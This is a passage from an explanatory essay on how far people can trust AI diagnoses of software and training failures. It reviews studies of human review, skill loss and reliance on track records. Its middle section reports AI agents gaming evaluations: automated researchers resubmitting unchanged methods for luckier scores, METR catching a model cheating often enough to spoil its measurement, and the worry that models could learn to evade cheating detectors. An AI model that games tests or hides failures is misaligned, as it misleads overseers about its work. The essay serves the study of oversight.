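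The agents may still have understood some of the causes, which may have helped them choose what to try. But the breadth of the measurements seems to have mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

This approach avoids endless checking as long as the benchmarks measure the behaviour you care about. It offers little help with a new or rare kind of failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If something in that training had caused the bad behaviour originally, it could do so again, and a company that never found the cause wouldn't know to expect this.

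### Diagnosticians that chase a score

A measured result is a good stopping point only if the AI achieved it without cheating. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts by the automated researchers and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating.

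Even without cheating, an AI can find a useless repair that passes a noisy test by luck. If each useless repair has a 5% chance of passing, an AI that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores are probably too high for this reason, since each was the best of about 150. An engineer can guard against this by retesting the winning repair on new runs.

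In June 2026, METR found that cheating could make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half of the time. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested the same way.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the usual approach, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, or overestimate the model if METR missed some of the cheating.

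These were general software tasks, so the results don't show how often the model would cheat when diagnosing a failure. But a diagnostician that gets credit whenever a failure stops has a similar incentive to cheat, because it can earn credit by making the failure harder to see. It is therefore safer to run the final test on a system the diagnostician can't change, with cases it hasn't seen. The automated researchers' scoring program was separate for this reason.

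Finding no cheating is not entirely reassuring either. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An AI company would then need to check its cheating detector, which brings back the problem of endless checking.

### Where checking can stop cheaply

The cost of a good check depends mostly on whether you can repeat the failure and recognise the right result.

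| Kind of failure | A practical place to stop | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A program crashes every time | Remove the suspected cause, then restore it | Very little, if each run is short |
| A program gives a wrong answer and the right one is known | Predict its answers to new inputs, then run them | Choosing inputs that separate the rival diagnoses |
| A job fails in one run out of ten | Repeat the intervention test dozens of times | The cost of the runs |
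| A three-week training run fails | Reproduce the failure in a much smaller run | Some failures may appear only at full size |
| A model behaves badly | Change the evidence it sees or its training, then rerun it | Knowing whether the test covers real situations |
| A silent bug has no specification or known right answer | None that is cheap | Someone has to establish what the system should do |

For crashes and wrong answers, an unreliable AI diagnosis may not matter much. If the AI is right only 20% of the time and each test takes a minute, an engineer can test its suggestions until one passes, then confirm that one by testing a new prediction from it. For an expensive training run, the engineer could ask the AI to find the smallest experiment that reproduces the failure. The AI might need days to find one, but the engineer could then check the diagnosis in minutes.

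## What must people still know to rely on an AI diagnosis?

Even when a test takes only a minute, the person running it must know what result to expect. If an AI blames the loader, counting the records the loader delivers before it sends its signal helps only someone who knows there should be 50,000.

How much people need to know depends on how they use the AI. A company could keep engineers who can diagnose failures without it, or engineers who know enough to judge the AI's diagnosis and have it tested, even if they could not have found the cause themselves. Or it could act on the AI's diagnoses without examining them, because the AI has usually been right before.

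| | Diagnose unaided | Judge and test | Go by track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need to know | How the system works, what it should do and how to search for a fault | What the system should do, what rival explanations predict and what evidence is missing | How often the AI has been right, and about which kinds of failure |
| Main cost | Regular practice on real failures, often more slowly than an AI would handle them | Time spent checking each diagnosis | Establishing the causes of many past failures independently |
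| What defeats it | A system that grows or changes faster than people can learn it | A plausible account of a system nobody has studied | A new kind of failure |

### Diagnosing without the AI

Engineers who can find causes themselves can catch a wrong AI diagnosis by reaching a different one. But Bainbridge argued that people keep this kind of knowledge only by using it, and an AI that diagnoses most failures leaves engineers little practice.

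*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning. The participants were 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half of them had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

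The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. They hadn't planned to compare question types, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

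Some developers used the assistant and still learned a lot. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four others who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24% and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who understood least may have asked for the most help.

People might learn more from an AI tool designed for teaching. In a study based on the bar examination for lawyers, *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that people learned about half a standard deviation more from such a tool than from an ordinary assistant. But the comparison doesn't show whether they learned more than they would have without AI.

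The trial by Shen and Tamkin measured what people learned about a new library in about an hour. It doesn't show whether an engineer with ten years of debugging experience would lose any of that skill, or how much anyone would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent's user doesn't have to work out what to ask.

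People at OpenAI already seem to be getting less practice at diagnosing one another's failures. Several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance has fallen this year and that one team has stopped holding them. The company links this to how well coding agents troubleshoot its research infrastructure. The change gives the experts more time to improve their systems, but they also see fewer unfamiliar problems.

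The volume of AI work also makes it hard for people to know every system well enough to diagnose its failures. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. A company could still keep its engineers able to diagnose failures without AI in a few systems where a mistake would do serious harm. The engineers would need to diagnose some real failures in those systems before they saw the AI's answer.

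### How often people still step in

OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and an AI classifier sorted the tasks.

OpenAI describes the interventions as "significant human steering" but doesn't break them down by kind. That breakdown would be useful because different interventions require different knowledge. A researcher who tells an agent that it has blamed the wrong component needs to understand the system, one who explains what the experiment was for needs to remember its purpose, and one who approves access to a computing cluster may need neither.

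The figure covers all sorts of research tasks, so it doesn't measure diagnosis specifically, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without the intervention. It is still good evidence that OpenAI's researchers weren't yet handing over a day's work and waiting for the answer.

### Is judging easier than diagnosing?

Checking a diagnosis is often easier than finding it. An engineer who would never have suspected the loader can still count its records once an AI suggests it as the cause. The AI has searched through the possible causes, so the engineer has to check only one.

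This works best when the failure is easy to reproduce and the engineer knows the right result. It is much harder when the engineer can read the AI's explanation but not test it. In the earlier example of a training job that kept restarting, an AI might blame the new data loader because the timing fits and the loader's errors fill the logs. To doubt this explanation, the engineer would have to know that the storage server normally reports its memory use and notice that it had stopped.

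*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge short technical claims. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a condition is false. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers small functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and asked whether the assertion was correct.

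The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident either way, at roughly 4 out of 5. The researchers found no sign that more experienced programmers did better.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion was wrong when the first list contained one of those items twice. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it would reject the right answer, [1], and require [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong. Running it on those two lists would have exposed the mistake in seconds, but only if someone had thought to test a repeated item.

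Suppose 70 of an AI's 100 diagnoses were right, and engineers judged them as well as these programmers judged assertions. The engineers would accept about 52 of the right diagnoses and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. An accepted diagnosis would have a 77% chance of being right, compared with 70% if nobody checked. Engineers who ran tests should do better, while those who judged a long explanation of an unfamiliar system might do worse.

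### Why a fluent explanation is hard to judge

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), Diomidis Spinellis gives several reasons why people struggle to review AI-written code. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. If an AI makes the change and it passes the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal that the reviewer didn't understand it.

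People are also bad at noticing when they don't understand something. Spinellis cites research in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers. He adds that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong. A human programmer's mistake is often easier to spot because a reviewer thinks about the problem differently.

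An engineer who finds the cause of a failure by hand usually learns something about the system. If an AI supplies the cause and a working repair, the engineer can fix the failure while learning almost nothing.

Spinellis draws mostly on general psychology, not on experiments with AI-written code. Results from Kaufman and colleagues partly support him, because the programmers in their experiment were as confident when wrong as when right. But he expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, and the experiment found no sign of that.

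Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. Kaufman and colleagues gave programmers a plain-English description of most of the assertions, but on average the descriptions made no significant difference to the programmers' accuracy. When a description left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no description. That difference may be due to chance, but the incomplete descriptions made the programmers significantly more confident.

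Surveys can easily miss this problem. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers judged AI explanations of failed automated builds and tests to be correct in over 80% of their ratings. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) measured programmers' performance as well as their opinions. The programmers found AI-written versions of Python's error messages clearer than the originals, but they didn't reliably fix more bugs, work faster or need fewer attempts.

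### Working with an AI critic

OpenAI tested a similar division of labour with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed the code with or without CriticGPT's help. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

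CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did by themselves, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could make it write longer reviews, which caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. They couldn't say what the best balance between the two was.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The AI found most of the bugs and the people filtered out some of its mistakes, which is the intended division of work when people judge an AI's findings. But the programs were short, the contractors could run them, and no bug was spread over several files.

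A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers looked for planted problems in small programs, either on their own or starting from a ChatGPT review. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who received these reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without one.

The developers kept about four fifths of the points in ChatGPT's reviews and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. They also didn't save a significant amount of time. Developers given a review that listed every planted problem usually kept all the problems on the list. So people can recognise a good review, but an incomplete one seems to stop them from looking elsewhere. The researchers suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own. An engineer could likewise write down a few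 suspected causes before reading an AI's diagnosis.

Checking also takes time. In a randomised trial at Meta, reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that the slowdown disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers by default and left them to the people who had written the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. If most suggestions are not worth adopting, people spend much of their checking time on ones they will reject.

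### Engineers who trusted the diagnosis

These experiments concern code review and short claims about code. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, studied diagnosis itself by building an AI assistant that investigates failures in Kubernetes clusters. It named the right cause for all ten faults they inserted to test it. Six engineers at the company where they tested it then read a selection of its reports.

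All six trusted the diagnoses but doubted the recommended repairs. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." Their doubts were reasonable, since one repair was to look for a missing file in the wrong online registry. But a wrong address in a command is easier to catch than a cause the report doesn't mention.

One engineer described a real incident of that kind. The assistant correctly reported that the cluster couldn't download a program it needed. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon cloud account had deleted the program. The assistant had no access to that account, and nothing in its report showed that the explanation was incomplete. An engineer who knew about clean-up rules could have asked why the program was missing, while someone who didn't might have restored the program and left the rule in place.

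Two people scored the ten reports against a fixed list of criteria. A practising engineer at the company then reviewed the scores and lowered four that both scorers had set at the maximum. In one case, the diagnosis had overlooked a reference to a configuration file. Neither scorer noticed, presumably because they knew less about running these systems.

The engineers said the assistant saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system but only two to five minutes on routine problems. So it helped most where they were least able to judge its answers. Their own company developed the assistant, which may also have made them rate it more favorably.

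Checking the evidence an AI cites is useful, but it can lead an engineer to reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a system that correctly diagnosed one network fault in all five attempts but cited the wrong evidence each time. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own diagnostic product, OpenAI's Codex had to explain an incident that had never happened. It blamed some connection errors on a program that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. The errors and the restart were both real, so an engineer who looked them up would have found what Codex described.

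People who can't judge a claim about code may ask another AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. An AI's criticism of the code seemed right to one scientist, who couldn't be certain without reading all the code. Another checked a criticism with Claude Code. That scientist was then relying on Claude's track record, though the answer may well have been right.

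### Going by the record

Relying on a track record can be reasonable. Most patients can't check a surgeon's diagnosis, and few airline passengers could check a mechanic's. They rely on these experts partly because other experts have trained and tested them, and because someone investigates serious failures.

A company could treat an AI diagnostician in the same way. The engineers in the *ARGUS* study wanted something close to this. Once the assistant had been right often enough, they would let it run a few approved commands and then allow it more, though none of them proposed full autonomy.

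An AI's record of correct diagnoses has to be long to justify much confidence. An AI that is wrong 26% of the time would still get ten out of ten right about once in twenty tries. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 correct diagnoses in a row. A new model may also behave differently from the one that produced the record, and Anthropic released three versions of Claude Sonnet between February and September 2026.

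Someone also has to establish the right answers. If the company counts a diagnosis as correct whenever the repair works, the record will include wrong diagnoses whose repairs happened to work. It will also leave out bugs that nobody has noticed. A record is most reliable when it comes from tests that don't depend on opinion, or from people who can still diagnose the failures themselves.

New kinds of failure are the hardest problem. Suppose an AI has diagnosed 1,000 past failures. It was right about 940 of the 950 that were of familiar kinds, and about 10 of the 50 that were new when they occurred. It was therefore right 95% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time on new kinds of failure.

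An AI's success at diagnosing familiar failures is some evidence that it can diagnose new ones. Skills such as reading logs accurately and designing good experiments will probably be useful whatever has gone wrong. But the AI could also have succeeded by recognising causes it had seen before, which would help much less with new failures.

A company could get better evidence by scoring the AI separately on the first failure of each kind. It would have to decide what counts as a new kind before it knew whether the AI had succeeded, and it might take years to collect 50 examples. Even then, the score would help only if someone recognised that the next failure was new. An AI that treated the failure as familiar could give a confident wrong answer, and people who had stopped studying the system might have no reason to question that answer.
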